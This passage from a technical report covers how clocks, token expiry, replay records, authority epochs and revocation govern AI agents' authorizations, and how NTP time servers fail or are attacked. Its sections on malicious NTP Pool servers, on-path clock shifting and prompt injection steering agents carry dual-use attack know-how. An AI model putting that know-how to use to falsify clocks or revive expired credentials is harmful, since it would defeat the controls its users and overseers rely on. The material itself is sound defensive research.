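Tokens are commonly JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed sets of named fields. Agents use them with one another as well as with tools. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) reports that Google's Agent2Agent protocol relies on short-lived JWTs to carry an agent's identity from one agent to the next.

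*JSON Web Token (JWT)*, RFC 7519 (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), defines the format. It has optional fields for the issue time, the expiry and the not-before time, each given in seconds since the start of 1970. A checker may allow a small tolerance, "usually no more than a few minutes". If the issuer in the earlier token example had omitted the not-before time, the checker would not have made the refusal that exposed the slow clock.

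OAuth, the standard framework that lets users authorize programs to act on their accounts, also gives the client its token's lifetime in seconds. A harness can therefore schedule renewals with a monotonic clock and ignore the date. The gateway still needs a wall clock to check the expiry.

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell et al., 2023) describes a way to tie a token to a private key. The client uses the key to sign a small proof for each request. The proof contains the address of the request, a unique identifier and the time of signing. The server accepts each proof for only seconds or minutes, and can reject repeats by remembering the identifiers for that long.

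The time of signing comes from the client's clock, so the server rejects proofs from a client whose clock is badly wrong. Someone who briefly controls the client could also create proofs dated in the future and use them later. Gong found a similar problem with messages from a fast clock. As a remedy, the server can supply a nonce that the client must include in its next proof. If the nonce encodes the server's own time, the client's clock skew has no effect. The RFC makes server nonces optional. A server can include the next nonce in a normal response, which saves the extra exchange that nonces otherwise need.

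More advanced cryptography does not remove the need for this kind of check. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that an agent prove that a specific request satisfies a policy without revealing the private information that makes the agent eligible. Each request includes a nonce and a timestamp or validity epoch. The proof establishes which agent is asking, what it is requesting, in which context, and that the policy allows it, but not that the request is new. Because a proof remains mathematically correct however old it is, the paper treats replay protection as a separate check that requires stored state.

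The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools, bases its authorization rules on OAuth. In the November 2025 version, authorization is optional and the rules cover servers reached over HTTP. The client must send its token with every request, even within one session. The server must reject any token that has expired or was not issued for that server. The specification recommends short-lived tokens but does not specify a lifetime, so each operator chooses one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) points out that these rules do not address whether the reasons for trusting the agent still apply.

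Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, includes more of the user's intention in the credential. In its first version, an intent mandate is a signed document that describes what the agent may buy and when the permission expires. A cart mandate fixes the items and the price, and has its own expiry time. The merchant signs the cart with a JWT, for which the protocol suggests a lifetime of 5 to 15 minutes. A single purchase can depend on three expiry times, one from the user's side and two from the merchant's, and a payment processor may have to compare all three with its own clock.

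### Tokens that outlast or interrupt a task

Even if all of these clocks were perfect, the agent's authority could outlast its task. The invoice token in the example expires at 09:16, so if the agent pays at 09:10, the token remains valid for another six minutes. During that time, a mistake or a malicious instruction could lead the agent to use it for something else.

A slow task causes the opposite problem. If the supplier's website delays the agent until 09:17, the token expires before the payment. The agent requests another, but the authorization server may be unable to determine whether the request continues the approved task or starts a new one. It can issue a token without asking the user and risk authorizing a payment the user never approved, or it can ask the user to approve the same invoice twice.

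Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization decay for the general problem that authority appropriate at the start of a task becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the task goes on. An action that was acceptable as the first step may be unacceptable as the fiftieth. They recommend that a system track the lifetimes of both the task and the token, the time of approval, the time of the last policy check, the task's current stage, the number of actions taken and whether anyone has revoked the authority.

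Their reasons to revoke an agent's credentials include completing or cancelling the task, removing a tool, changing the model or its prompt, leaking a credential, and detecting unusual behaviour or an injected instruction. An issuer cannot predict when these events will happen, so a fixed expiry date is a poor substitute for revocation and at best a guess about when the first of them will occur.

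Shajari gives an example from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance. A purchasing agent obtains an authorization token for a workflow, and the user's spending limit is then reduced. The agent still completes the purchase because the token has not expired. A shorter token lifetime would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

### Records of used authorizations

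Another failure occurs when the agent uses a valid authorization more than once. Suppose the $500 payment succeeds but the network loses the confirmation. The agent cannot determine whether it has paid, so it requests authorization again. An issuer that records only which tokens have been used will find that the first is spent and issue a second. The supplier will then receive $1,000, even though the agent used each token only once and before it expired.

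In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay and measure how often agents cause it. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran every combination three times. The agents repeated an equivalent request in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. These repeats are too common to treat as a rare fault, though the overall figure does not measure how often they happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose only uncertain outcomes.

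The CapLease system keeps a permanent record of each authorization, not of each token. The record identifies the user, the exact action and its target, the user's confirmation, and the number of times the agent may perform the action. If the agent asks again based on the same confirmation, the issuer returns the existing record rather than creating a new allowance.

Each permitted use passes through three states, starting as issued. Before calling the tool, the program that executes the action changes the state to prepared, in a single step that only one of several competing workers can complete. It then calls the tool with a fixed key for that use. Once the tool returns a receipt with the same key, the use becomes committed. If no receipt arrives, the program tries again with the same key, and a tool that recognises the key returns the earlier result without repeating the payment.

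In the tests, when the issuer tracked only tokens, it granted a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. CapLease prevented every duplicate and still allowed the first legitimate action. It also worked in 12,000 tests in which Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes at different points. A second design, which kept the same records on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them, worked equally well. The protection therefore comes from the stored record, not the token's format. The extra steps took less than a millisecond on average.

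CapLease moves much of the trust from clocks to storage. If an administrator restores the record database from an old backup, the system loses its record of recent uses and can allow them again. The failure would be silent because every check would appear to work. The tool must also honour the key. The researchers saw duplicate effects with a tool that did not, because their records could limit how many times an action was approved but not how many times the tool carried it out.

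The system must also recognise when two differently written requests would have the same effect. Tool-specific rules reduced the share of equivalent requests it failed to recognise from 13.9% to 0.9%. The remaining 0.9% matters because the system treats an unrecognised repeat as a different action.

CapLease still uses a clock to check each record's validity period before the program prepares a use. But the record limits the effect of a clock error. If the clock is 40 minutes slow, the agent might make the $500 payment 40 minutes after its authorization should have ended, but only once.

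Expiry also limits storage, because a system that relied on records alone would have to keep all of them forever. But if a system deletes each record once the authorization has expired, setting the clock back could make a used authorization acceptable again, with no record that it was used. To prevent this, an operator could keep records well past their expiry, or save the latest time the system has reached and reject any earlier time, as Amsüss proposes for devices with no trusted clock.

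*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparable mechanism, although its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or tool result steers an agent. PACE checks each tool call immediately before it runs, and its verifier certifies one specific call under the current policy. For deployments spread over several machines, PACE also specifies a single-use token tied to that certificate. The token covers the attempt's identifier, a sequence number, the versions of the policy and of the agent's history, and cryptographic fingerprints of the call and of any restrictions on it. Before using the token, the component that runs the call checks that both versions are still current.

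The token contains no time of day, so a wrong clock cannot make a spent token usable again. But the user's authority, from which PACE works out what the agent may do, can still have an expiry time. The one-shot mechanism also requires storage that nobody can roll back, such as for the verifier's sequence number and the current versions. It ensures that a token is used only once, but whether a tool performs the action exactly once depends on the tool.

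There is much less evidence for one-shot tokens than for CapLease. Li and colleagues describe them in an appendix but did not include them in the system they tested, where freshness checks work only within a single process. That system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, but those results concern its defence against injected instructions and are not evidence for one-shot tokens.

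### Authority epochs

A record of past uses does not help when an agent should no longer be allowed to take an action it has not yet taken. Shajari addresses this case with authority epochs, which are version numbers for what an agent may currently do. The number increases each time those permissions change and only then, unlike the epoch identifiers used in remote attestation, which a distributor replaces at regular intervals.

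Suppose a trading agent receives permission to place an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. The market then becomes more volatile than it was in the agent's tests, so the system lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to epoch 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the gateway compares the two epoch numbers and rejects it. The agent can ask again under the new limit. If the gateway had relied only on a token valid for an hour, the order would have gone through.

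Shajari tested this with a trading program and a simulated broker. The program authorized an action under epoch 1, then a change in conditions reduced the agent's authority and the epoch became 2. The gateway then rejected the old authorization without calling the broker. In a control test, changing a dashboard's colour theme did not change the epoch, and an earlier authorization still worked. These tests show that the logic works in one program, but they do not measure how reliable it would be across a network.

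The scheme depends on someone noticing and reporting the relevant changes. If no monitor reports the volatile market, the epoch stays at 41 and the order proceeds with no warning, even though every clock is correct. Some changes also depend on time, because the evidence that supports an agent's authority, such as an evaluation, can expire. If the system that tracks the evidence has a slow clock, it will keep relying on an expired evaluation and will not advance the epoch.

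Authorization also depends on time when a gateway is far from the central service. The gateway may keep a local copy of the current epoch, which can be out of date. Shajari proposes a limit on the copy's age, after which the gateway must refuse the action or ask the central service. A monotonic clock can measure the time since the copy arrived, but not how long it was delayed on the way. An operator who sets the limit at 30 seconds therefore accepts that an agent may keep a withdrawn permission for at least that long.

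The authority can also change just after the gateway has checked it. To close this gap, the broker would have to compare the epochs as part of accepting the order, and many outside services cannot do this. The prototype does not include this check. Because one number covers all of an agent's permissions, a change to a trading limit also cancels pending actions unrelated to trading. Separate numbers for separate tasks would avoid this, but the prototype does not have them.

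### Revocation as data

An epoch shows that some permission has changed, while a revocation withdraws a particular permission. A gateway usually checks for revocations by contacting a server or downloading a list. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) is designed to make authorization decisions without a network, for example in a disaster area. The system is not specific to AI agents, but an agent on a disconnected machine would face the same difficulty.

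Vouchsafe uses signed tokens to state facts, delegate trust and revoke earlier statements. A delegation token endorses an earlier token, possibly with restrictions. A revocation token cancels a specific earlier statement, and a "burn" token ends an identity altogether. To decide whether an action is allowed, the checker removes the cancelled tokens from those it has and looks for a chain of endorsements from someone it trusts to the agent. Two checkers with the same tokens and the same trusted parties reach the same answer.

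They may not have the same tokens, however. Kuri deliberately separates the decision from the delivery of tokens, and any delivery method can be used. A checker that never receives a revocation will keep accepting the cancelled permission, and its calculation will be correct for the tokens it has. The checker cannot detect the omission from those tokens alone. The risk is greatest if the agent delivers the tokens, because it can keep a permission by leaving out the token that cancels it.

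Expiry is useful here because it requires no message. If a user revokes a 15-minute token at 09:05 and the gateway never receives the revocation, the token still stops working at 09:16. Revocation and expiry both fail only if the revocation goes missing and the gateway's clock is also wrong, and these faults will often have separate causes. But an attacker who can interfere with the gateway's network connection might cause both by blocking revocations and altering the time the gateway receives.

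### Budgets per period and budgets in total

Operators often limit how many calls an agent can make per minute or how much it can spend per day. A per-minute limit mainly protects the service from overload. A daily spending limit is meant to contain the damage from a mistake, but it does this less well than it may appear.

Consider an agent with a budget of $500 a day that works on a task for a week. It can spend $500 just before midnight on the first evening and start again a minute later. In general, if the budget is B per period P and the count resets at fixed times, the most the agent can spend in a stretch of length T is

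B × (⌈T/P⌉ + 1),

where ⌈T/P⌉ is T/P rounded up to a whole number. For a week this comes to $4,000, with a perfect clock. If the clock jumps forward past another midnight, the agent gains another $500.

A daily budget also requires agreement about when the day begins. If the operator has servers in London and New York, and each resets its own count at local midnight, an agent that can use both has two budgets. Keeping a shared count on one machine avoids this, but the reset then depends on that machine's clock.

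A limit on total uses does not reset after a set period, so it does not depend on a clock. Xu and colleagues tested authorizations for one, two, five and ten uses in 7,896 cases. The agents never exceeded the limit, and they could always use their full allowance when entitled to it. Similarly, an agent with a total budget of $500 can spend up to $500 whether the task takes an hour or a week.

Sub-agents complicate both kinds of limit. If each of ten sub-agents has its own limit of 100 calls a minute, together they can make 1,000. CapLease subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from the main agent's when the main agent delegates, so they cannot both use the same part of it. A rate limit would need a similar division, or a single counter for the whole group.

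Total limits don't restrict how fast an agent acts, so an agent stuck in a loop can use up its allowance in seconds, before anyone notices. They are also hard to set for open-ended work such as answering customers' questions, where nobody knows in advance how many calls the agent will need. For such work, a rate limit gives people time to respond, and a total limit caps the loss if they don't. If an operator can use only one of them for payments, the total limit is better because its protection does not depend on someone reacting in time.

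### Short and long lifetimes

The main argument for short-lived tokens is that a thief has less time to use them. Suppose a token lasts for L minutes and the checker has a tolerance of τ minutes. If someone steals it at a random moment during its life, and the clocks are correct, the thief can use it for an average of

L/2 + τ

minutes. With a tolerance of five minutes, reducing the lifetime from an hour to five minutes lowers the average from 35 minutes to 7.5. Reducing it further, to one minute, lowers it only to 5.5. Beyond a certain point, the tolerance matters more than the lifetime, and an operator who wants more protection needs more accurate clocks so that the tolerance can be smaller.

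Some operators want very short token lifetimes for agents, but their supplier may not allow them. Okta, which sells identity management software, sets a minimum of five minutes for all access tokens, including those for AI agents. Customers can write code that requests a lifetime in seconds when a token is issued, but the minimum still applies. Okta explains only that its platform enforces the limit everywhere. Clock skew is a plausible reason, but the company does not mention it. A lower minimum for agents is on its product roadmap.

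For now, Okta suggests that customers combine five-minute tokens with additional validation logic and design their agents to tolerate that minimum lifetime. It also warns that changing the token lifetime affects every client of the same authorization server. An operator who shortens it for one agent will also make ordinary applications renew their tokens more often, unless the agent has its own authorization server.

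The first drawback of short token lifetimes is frequent renewal. An agent that works for eight hours needs eight one-hour tokens or 96 five-minute ones, and each renewal could interrupt the task. If a person has to approve each renewal, that person will soon stop reading the requests. Surapani and colleagues warn, without measuring the effect, that repeated requests lead to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants, which would leave the user with less protection than a longer-lived token.

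Automatic renewal avoids the fatigue, but the harness must hold a longer-lived credential to obtain new tokens. Anyone who steals that credential can also keep renewing. The short lifetime still helps if only a token leaks, for example through a log file, but it helps much less if someone takes over the machine running the harness.

Short tokens are also more sensitive to clock errors. Suppose a checker's clock is four minutes fast and the checker allows no tolerance. A one-hour token then works for 56 minutes, which the user may never notice, but a five-minute token works for only one minute. The harness still expects the token to last five minutes, so the agent keeps presenting it for the other four and the checker refuses it. The operator can raise the tolerance to stop the errors, but then a stolen token also works for longer.

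Much of this conflict comes from using one lifetime both to limit how long a stolen token works and to represent the user's consent, which an operator can separate. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reading, checks at the service for medium-risk actions, and renewed human approval for high-risk ones such as payments and deletions. In the invoice example, the user would approve one payment of $500, and a permanent record would ensure that the agent made it only once. The token could then expire and be renewed every few minutes without further approval from the user. The approval would still need to expire in case the agent never paid, but it could last a day instead of 15 minutes, so an error of a few minutes in the gateway's clock would make little difference.

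## The Network Time Protocol: the 2012 Naval Observatory fault and the 2015 studies

Software keeps the clock on a gateway or laptop accurate by repeatedly correcting it with the time from other computers. It gets that time through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which dates from 1985 and is still the internet's usual method. If those computers give the wrong time, every check that uses the corrected clock can go wrong at once.

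### How NTP measures a clock error

NTP arranges clocks in layers called strata. Stratum 0 consists of reference clocks, such as atomic clocks and GPS receivers, which are not on the network. A stratum 1 server connects directly to a reference clock, a stratum 2 server takes its time from stratum 1, and so on. An error near the top can therefore reach a very large number of machines below.

A client reads a server's clock by sending a request and waiting for the reply. The client records the time on its own clock when it sends the request (T1) and when it receives the reply (T4). The server records the time on its clock when the request arrives (T2) and when it sends the reply (T3). As APNIC Labs' *Revisiting Time* explains, the client then calculates two figures:

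delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

offset = ½ × [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

The delay is the time the two messages spent on the network. The offset is how far the client's clock is behind the server's. T2 − T1 equals the offset plus the outward delay, and T3 − T4 equals the offset minus the return delay, so if the two delays are equal, averaging these differences cancels the delays and gives the offset.

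Suppose the client's clock is five seconds slow and each message takes 40 ms. The client sends its request at T1 = 100.000 by its own clock, when the true time is 105.000. The request arrives at T2 = 105.040, the server replies a millisecond later at T3 = 105.041, and the client receives the reply at T4 = 100.081. The delay is 0.081 − 0.001 = 0.080 seconds. The offset is ½ × (5.040 + 4.960) = 5.000 seconds, so the client moves its clock forward by five seconds.

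If the request had taken 70 ms and the reply 10 ms, the delay would still have been 0.080 seconds, but the calculated offset would have been 5.030 seconds. The client cannot detect this 30 ms error. However, the error can never exceed half the delay, so uneven network delays hardly matter to a control that works on a scale of minutes. False values of T2 and T3 matter much more, because the arithmetic does not limit how wrong they can be.

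The client uses the measurement with the lowest delay among its last eight, and corrects a small offset by running its clock slightly fast or slow. At a typical rate of half a millisecond per second, removing five seconds would take nearly three hours, so the standard client resets the clock in one step if the offset exceeds about an eighth of a second. If the offset exceeds 1,000 seconds, the client should refuse the correction and quit. That limit is 16 minutes and 40 seconds, so a correction within it can still set the clock back far enough to make an expired 15-minute token valid again.

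### Asking several servers or only one

A full NTP client queries several servers, looks for a majority whose times agree within the uncertainty of each measurement, and discards the rest. It needs at least five servers to tolerate two faulty ones, because the three correct servers then form a majority. If it has only two servers and they disagree, there is no majority.

Many devices nevertheless rely on one server at a time, partly because they use the Simple Network Time Protocol (SNTP), a reduced version of NTP for machines that need less accuracy. Its standards are written for clients that use a single server. Konjerla, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Are NTP clients always right?*, found that the default clients of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu were all based on SNTP. They gave each client three servers and watched it for 60 hours. Ubuntu's client, timesyncd, sent all 108 of its requests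 to one server. Windows used one server at a time and macOS two.

Querying more servers more often also increases network traffic. When Konjerla and colleagues compared timesyncd with Chrony, a full NTP client, Chrony sent about 11 times as many requests and 25 times as much data. Part of the extra data came from cryptographic protection, which timesyncd did not have.

Administrators sometimes deliberately choose a single time source so that their machines agree. One network operator reported advice to make every machine that used a database take its time from the database server, because a shared error did less harm than disagreement. This approach fails if the shared source's time suddenly changes.

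### The fault of 19 November 2012

The US Naval Observatory keeps official time for the US military and runs public stratum 1 servers. On 19 November 2012, two of them, named tick and tock, began reporting the year 2000. The Observatory's timekeepers said the fault lasted from 21:07 to 21:59 UTC. Guldenschuh (2012) passed their reply on to other operators in *NTP issues from 11/19/2012*.

Bambenek (2012), in *Behind the Random NTP Bizarreness of Incorrect Year Being Set*, attributed the fault to a reboot, after which a server somehow reverted to the year 2000. That explanation mentions only one server, but operators' logs show that both servers were wrong by the same amount, to within half a second. The error was 378,691,200 seconds, which is exactly 4,383 days, or 12 years including three leap days. The servers therefore had only the year wrong.

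Operators noticed the fault because their systems stopped working. Wolfe (2012) asked a mailing list for North American network operators whether anyone else's servers had jumped to the year 2000 and back. Others replied that Windows logins had failed on servers that had kept correct time for years. Another operator, Scott Voll, wrote in *NTP Issues Today* (2012) that he had to reboot everything once the time was right again, and called it a "major outage".

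Many of the failures involved Active Directory, the Windows system that manages an organisation's users and computers. Its central servers, called domain controllers, copy changes to one another and handle logins with Kerberos. One controller normally gets the time from an outside source and passes it to the rest, so a single bad reading could set a whole organisation's clocks back to 2000. Microsoft's *Revenge of Y2K and Other News* says this happened to the domain controllers of "many customers".

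Some of the damage appeared only after the clocks were corrected. A domain controller refuses to copy from a partner if the last successful copy is too old, typically 60 or 180 days, because the partner might bring back deleted accounts. Controllers that had copied data during the fault recorded the date as November 2000. When their clocks returned to 2012, that copy appeared to be 12 years old, so the control failed closed and they stopped copying.

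Administrators had to switch this protection off to make the repair and restore it afterwards. Morowczynski (2012), in *Fixing When Your Domain Traveled Back In Time*, told them to correct the clocks first, then look for deleted objects that might return, and only then allow copying. Skipping a step could have replaced a visible failure with one that went unnoticed.

The reports describe only what stopped working. A machine whose clock had gone back to 2000 would also have accepted credentials that had expired between 2000 and 2012, provided they had no not-before time later than its clock. But most credentials in use had been issued after 2000, so software that checked their not-before times would have refused them. The error was conspicuous because it was so large, and a server that went back by an hour would have caused far fewer complaints.

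### Which clients were protected

Clients with enough independent sources ignored the fault. One operator in Wolfe's thread had a server that compared 18 others, which between them used eight kinds of reference clock. It rejected the two Observatory servers as wrong. The operator called having a "primary" and a "backup" server the worst possible configuration for accurate time.

Another network in the thread had a similar weakness. Hundreds of its routers took their time from two apparently redundant internal servers. Both used the same Observatory server and one run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so neither had a majority to follow when the Observatory server's year changed.

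The 1,000-second limit protected these routers for only a few seconds. According to one router's log, its NTP client calculated a correction of minus 12 years, rejected it and quit. The router's operating system automatically restarted the client, which accepted the year 2000 within ten seconds. Many NTP clients accept a correction of any size when they start, because a machine's clock may have drifted far while the power was off.

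The router's clock stayed in 2000 for 36 minutes. When the correct time returned, the client rejected that too, then quit, restarted and accepted it. The log records the month, day and time but not the year, so anyone who read the timestamps without the NTP messages would have had no reason to think the clock had been wrong.

Windows domain controllers had a separate limit. From Windows Server 2008 onwards, they ignored any time more than 48 hours from their own, which protected them from the fault. Windows Server 2003 supported a limit but did not set one by default. On the night of the fault, *Did Your Active Directory Domain Time Just Jump To The Year 2000?* (Morowczynski, 2012) identified a missing limit as the likely cause of administrators' trouble.

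Microsoft had chosen not to set a limit on ordinary Windows workstations and servers. A limit that protects a correct clock can also stop a wrong one from being corrected. With a limit of one hour, for example, a computer mistakenly set to 3 a.m. instead of 3 p.m. could never correct itself. The limit also gives no protection while a machine restarts. Over the previous ten years, Microsoft had seen clocks in customers' networks jump by anything from days to decades, but never because a highly accurate server had supplied the wrong time.

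### What attackers could do in 2015

The 2012 fault was an accident, but NTP clients would have responded in the same way to a deliberately false time. Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues investigated such deliberate attacks in *Attacking the Network Time Protocol*. They began disclosing their results to software makers in August 2015 and published them in February 2016.

They considered two kinds of attacker. An on-path attacker can see and change the messages between a client and its server, either by controlling part of the route or by diverting the traffic. An off-path attacker can be anywhere on the internet and cannot see those messages, but can send forged ones.

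An on-path attacker could move a client's clock by years, mainly by exploiting the period after a restart, when the client accepts large corrections. Malhotra and colleagues calculated that without a restart, the 1,000-second limit on corrections meant it would take at least 114 days to move the clock by one year.

An off-path attacker could stop a client from correcting its clock by forging the message that NTP servers send to reduce a client's request rate. The client used T1 as a nonce to check that normal replies answered one of its own requests, but it did not apply this check to rate-limiting messages. A client that stops synchronizing drifts at the rate of its own oscillator. At 20 parts per million, drifting by five minutes would take nearly six months, so the attack does little immediate harm to most machines. It is more serious for a virtual machine, whose own clock may be much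 less accurate.

Off-path attackers could also change the time on some clients, but only if both client and server handled fragmented network packets in an unusual way. About 12,000 of the 13 million servers examined met the conditions for servers. Malhotra and colleagues could not safely measure how many clients met those for clients.

Malhotra and colleagues also scanned the internet in April 2015 and received replies from 10.1 million addresses. About 1.7 million were wrong by at least ten seconds. A second, partly overlapping group reported that their clocks were not synchronized, and the two groups together contained 3.7 million machines. Malhotra and colleagues thought that most of these errors probably affected only the machines themselves, because other clients would discard their answers. An error of ten seconds is also too small to leave most time-dependent controls vulnerable,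 so the number of bad clocks doesn't show how many systems were at risk.

Makers of NTP software quickly changed their clients to check the nonce on rate-limiting messages. For the other weaknesses, Malhotra and colleagues recommended that clients accept a large correction only on their first update, that administrators watch for unexpected restarts, and that operating systems refuse the unusual packet fragments. They also advised organisations to restrict who could send NTP messages to their machines.

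NTP already had cryptographic authentication, but few people used it. One method required each client and server to share a secret key in advance, and NIST distributed its keys only by post or fax. The other, called Autokey, was so weak that a lead developer of the standard NTP client wrote, "Nobody should be using autokey." Network Time Security, a later standard, is a practical replacement.

Authentication also has to show that a message is recent. *Attacking NTP's Authenticated Broadcast Mode* (Malhotra and Goldberg, 2016) examines a mode in which a server sends the time to many clients without waiting for requests. An on-path attacker could replay authenticated messages to keep a client's clock stuck at one time indefinitely. Malhotra and Goldberg disclosed the attack in October 2015 and advised against using broadcast mode unless a firewall protected both the server and its clients.

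### How large an error each application can withstand

Malhotra and colleagues ranked eight applications by how wrong a clock has to be before an attacker can exploit the error. The table lists their estimates from smallest error to largest.

| Application | Clock error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kerberos | Minutes | Servers accept timestamps only a few minutes old, so a slightly slow clock lets old messages pass. |
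| API authentication | Minutes | Services accept a signed request for a short time only. Amazon's S3 storage service allows 15 minutes. |
| Bitcoin | Hours | Nodes refuse blocks dated more than two hours ahead of their clocks, so a slow node can reject valid ones. |
| Internet routing (RPKI) | Days | The signed lists that show which networks may use which addresses typically expire within a day. A false clock can make an old, incomplete list look current. |
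| DNS caches | Days | Servers that look up domain names keep most answers for about a day. A clock that jumps forward discards them early. |
| DNSSEC | Months | Signatures on domain-name records last up to about 30 days. A fast clock rejects good records and a slow one accepts old ones. |
| HSTS | A year | A browser remembers for a set period, often a year, that a site requires encryption. A clock beyond that date makes it forget. |
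| TLS certificates | Years | Certificates prove a website's identity and used to last for years. The most useful ones to an attacker had stolen or weak keys and were several years old. |

In most rows, the clock error needed is about as long as the lifetime of whatever the clock is checking. Agents' access tokens often last between five minutes and an hour, so they belong near the top with Kerberos. The effects of an error differ. A Kerberos server with a slow clock fails open, whereas a domain-name server with a fast clock loses access to every signed domain. SIDN's *Security flaws in Network Time Protocol make other (security) protocols vulnerable* notes that some name servers now store an answer's remaining lifetime instead of an absolute expiry time, which makes them less dependent on the clock.

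The ranking also shows which systems a limit on clock corrections can protect. A 48-hour limit blocks sudden changes large enough to affect DNSSEC or HSTS, or to enable most attacks on TLS, but it permits changes large enough to affect Kerberos, signed requests or Bitcoin. NTP's 1,000-second limit protects more of the ranked systems but still leaves the shortest-lived credentials exposed. A much lower limit would protect those credentials better, but the client would refuse more legitimate corrections.

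### Shorter certificate lifetimes

The TLS row has changed most since 2015, when a public website's certificate could last up to 39 months. The maximum fell to 825 days in 2018, 398 days in 2020 and 200 days in March 2026. Browser makers and certificate issuers have agreed to cut it to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

Someone who steals a certificate's key can use it until the certificate expires, unless the issuer revokes it and browsers receive the revocation. A thief might have had years before needing to falsify a clock when certificates lasted 39 months, but has at most 47 days with a 47-day certificate. After that, setting a victim's clock back by days or weeks is enough to make a recently stolen certificate valid again, although an attacker who wants to use a weak key from ten years ago still needs to move the clock by years.

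Shorter lifetimes also make a slow clock easier to notice, because certificates have not-before times. Suppose websites replace their certificates only when they expire, and the replacement dates are spread evenly over the year. A client whose clock is e days slow will refuse a fraction e/L of current certificates, where L is their lifetime in days. If the clock is a week slow, it will refuse the certificates of 0.6% of sites with 39-month certificates, 3.5% with 200-day certificates and 15% with 47-day ones. A person browsing the web would soon see errors, but an agent that connects to only one or two services might not.

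### Malicious servers in the NTP Pool

Much of the work after 2015 considered malicious servers that send false time to their own clients. The NTP Pool is a directory of several thousand volunteer-run time servers. Many Linux systems, routers and household devices use it by default. A client that queries the pool receives up to four server addresses, usually in its own country. According to *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026), anyone can add a server by registering with an email address.

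Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira (2021), in *A Devil of a Time*, found that an attacker who controlled a few dozen influential servers could shift clocks by hours across Europe or the United States. Many other servers synchronized to those few, so the error would spread to clients that had never contacted the attacker's servers.

Adding new servers was easier and more effective. Volunteers can state how much traffic they are willing to handle, and the right settings gave a server about a thousand times as many clients, reaching hundreds of thousands an hour. If enough of a client's servers were malicious, they could move its clock by an hour in about 20 minutes, with no step exceeding the 1,000-second limit. Authentication would not prevent this, because the messages would come from the servers the client had chosen.

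At the time, the pool checked each server about every 12 minutes from a single monitoring machine and removed any that gave the wrong time. A malicious server could stay in the pool by giving the correct time to the monitor and the wrong time to everyone else. An attacker could also make honest servers appear wrong to the monitor, so that the pool removed them and sent more clients to the remaining servers. A trial system with 13 monitors had the same weakness.

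The pool now uses a distributed set of monitors to score each server from −100 to 20, and gives clients only servers that score above 10. A server's score falls when it gives the wrong time or does not answer. Distributing the monitors makes the score less dependent on one machine, but a server's operator can still identify the monitors' addresses. Researchers have recommended changing those addresses frequently.

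Consulting more servers can also protect a client. *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (Rozen-Schiff, Dolev and colleagues, 2024) describes Khronos, an addition to NTP developed from an earlier design called Chronos. A Chronos client keeps a list of hundreds of servers, queries a random 10 to 15 of them, discards the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Perry and colleagues warned that Chronos fails if too many servers on the list are malicious, and that wide use could multiply the load on many servers by 200 to 300. They also proposed changing how the pool assigns servers.

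In *On Borrowed Time*, Beverly and Rye (2026) measured how independent the pool's servers are. They collected data for nine months and found 6,242 active servers on 10 July 2025. The pool counts each internet address as a server, so one machine can appear several times. After allowing for shared machines, owners and networks, they counted 1,227 fully independent servers, or 19.7%. One account controlled more than 340 addresses. A client that compares four servers may therefore have fewer than four independent time sources, and one person may control most of the four servers.

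They also calculated that one new server with the highest traffic setting could attract at least half of the pool's traffic in more than half of all countries, and that ten or fewer such servers could do so in 90% of countries. To test this, they added two servers in Hungary that gave the correct time. The pool had previously given out six servers there for the newer IPv6 addresses. A day later, the two new servers accounted for 46.8% of those answers, slightly less than predicted.

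Removing a malicious server from the pool does not immediately protect its clients. Beverly and Rye ran an honest server that received about 350 million requests a day over IPv4. In the month after they removed it from the pool, it still received about 25 million a day, because many clients had saved its address. They recommended that the pool consider a server's age, owner and network when choosing which servers to give a client, and shared their findings with the pool's operators.

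### How current clients handle false time

Konjerla and colleagues tested how eight clients responded when all of their servers gave a false time. Each client first received the correct time, then the same false time from three servers that the researchers controlled. Because the servers agreed, a client could not detect the error by comparing them, so the result depended on what else it checked.

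The default clients of macOS and Ubuntu accepted every error the researchers tried, up to two years. The two-year change took about two hours on macOS and 13 minutes on Ubuntu. Windows accepted an error of 900 seconds but refused errors of a month or more, which is consistent with its documented limit of two weeks. In a longer test, after 36 hours, it accepted an error of one week. A coding agent that runs `date` on one of these machines would receive the false time.

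The other five clients, including Chrony and the standard NTP client, rejected all the false times. The 1,000-second limit can explain why they rejected the larger changes, but not why they rejected a change of 900 seconds, which the standard permits. Those runs lasted at least eight hours, but a slower change might still have succeeded. Each test began after the client had synchronized correctly, so the tests do not show what happens after a restart, which is when the routers accepted the wrong year in 2012.

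Apple told the researchers that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability and did not change it. Ubuntu had already planned to replace timesyncd with Chrony from its October 2025 release. The developers of timesyncd were adding support for Network Time Security, which would protect against an impostor but not against false times from a server that the client was configured to trust. Konjerla and colleagues also noted that OpenNTPd, one of the clients that refused the false times, compares the NTP time with the date that trusted websites send over encrypted connections, and rejects the NTP time if the difference is too large.

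## Windows Secure Time Seeding: a safeguard that set clocks wrong

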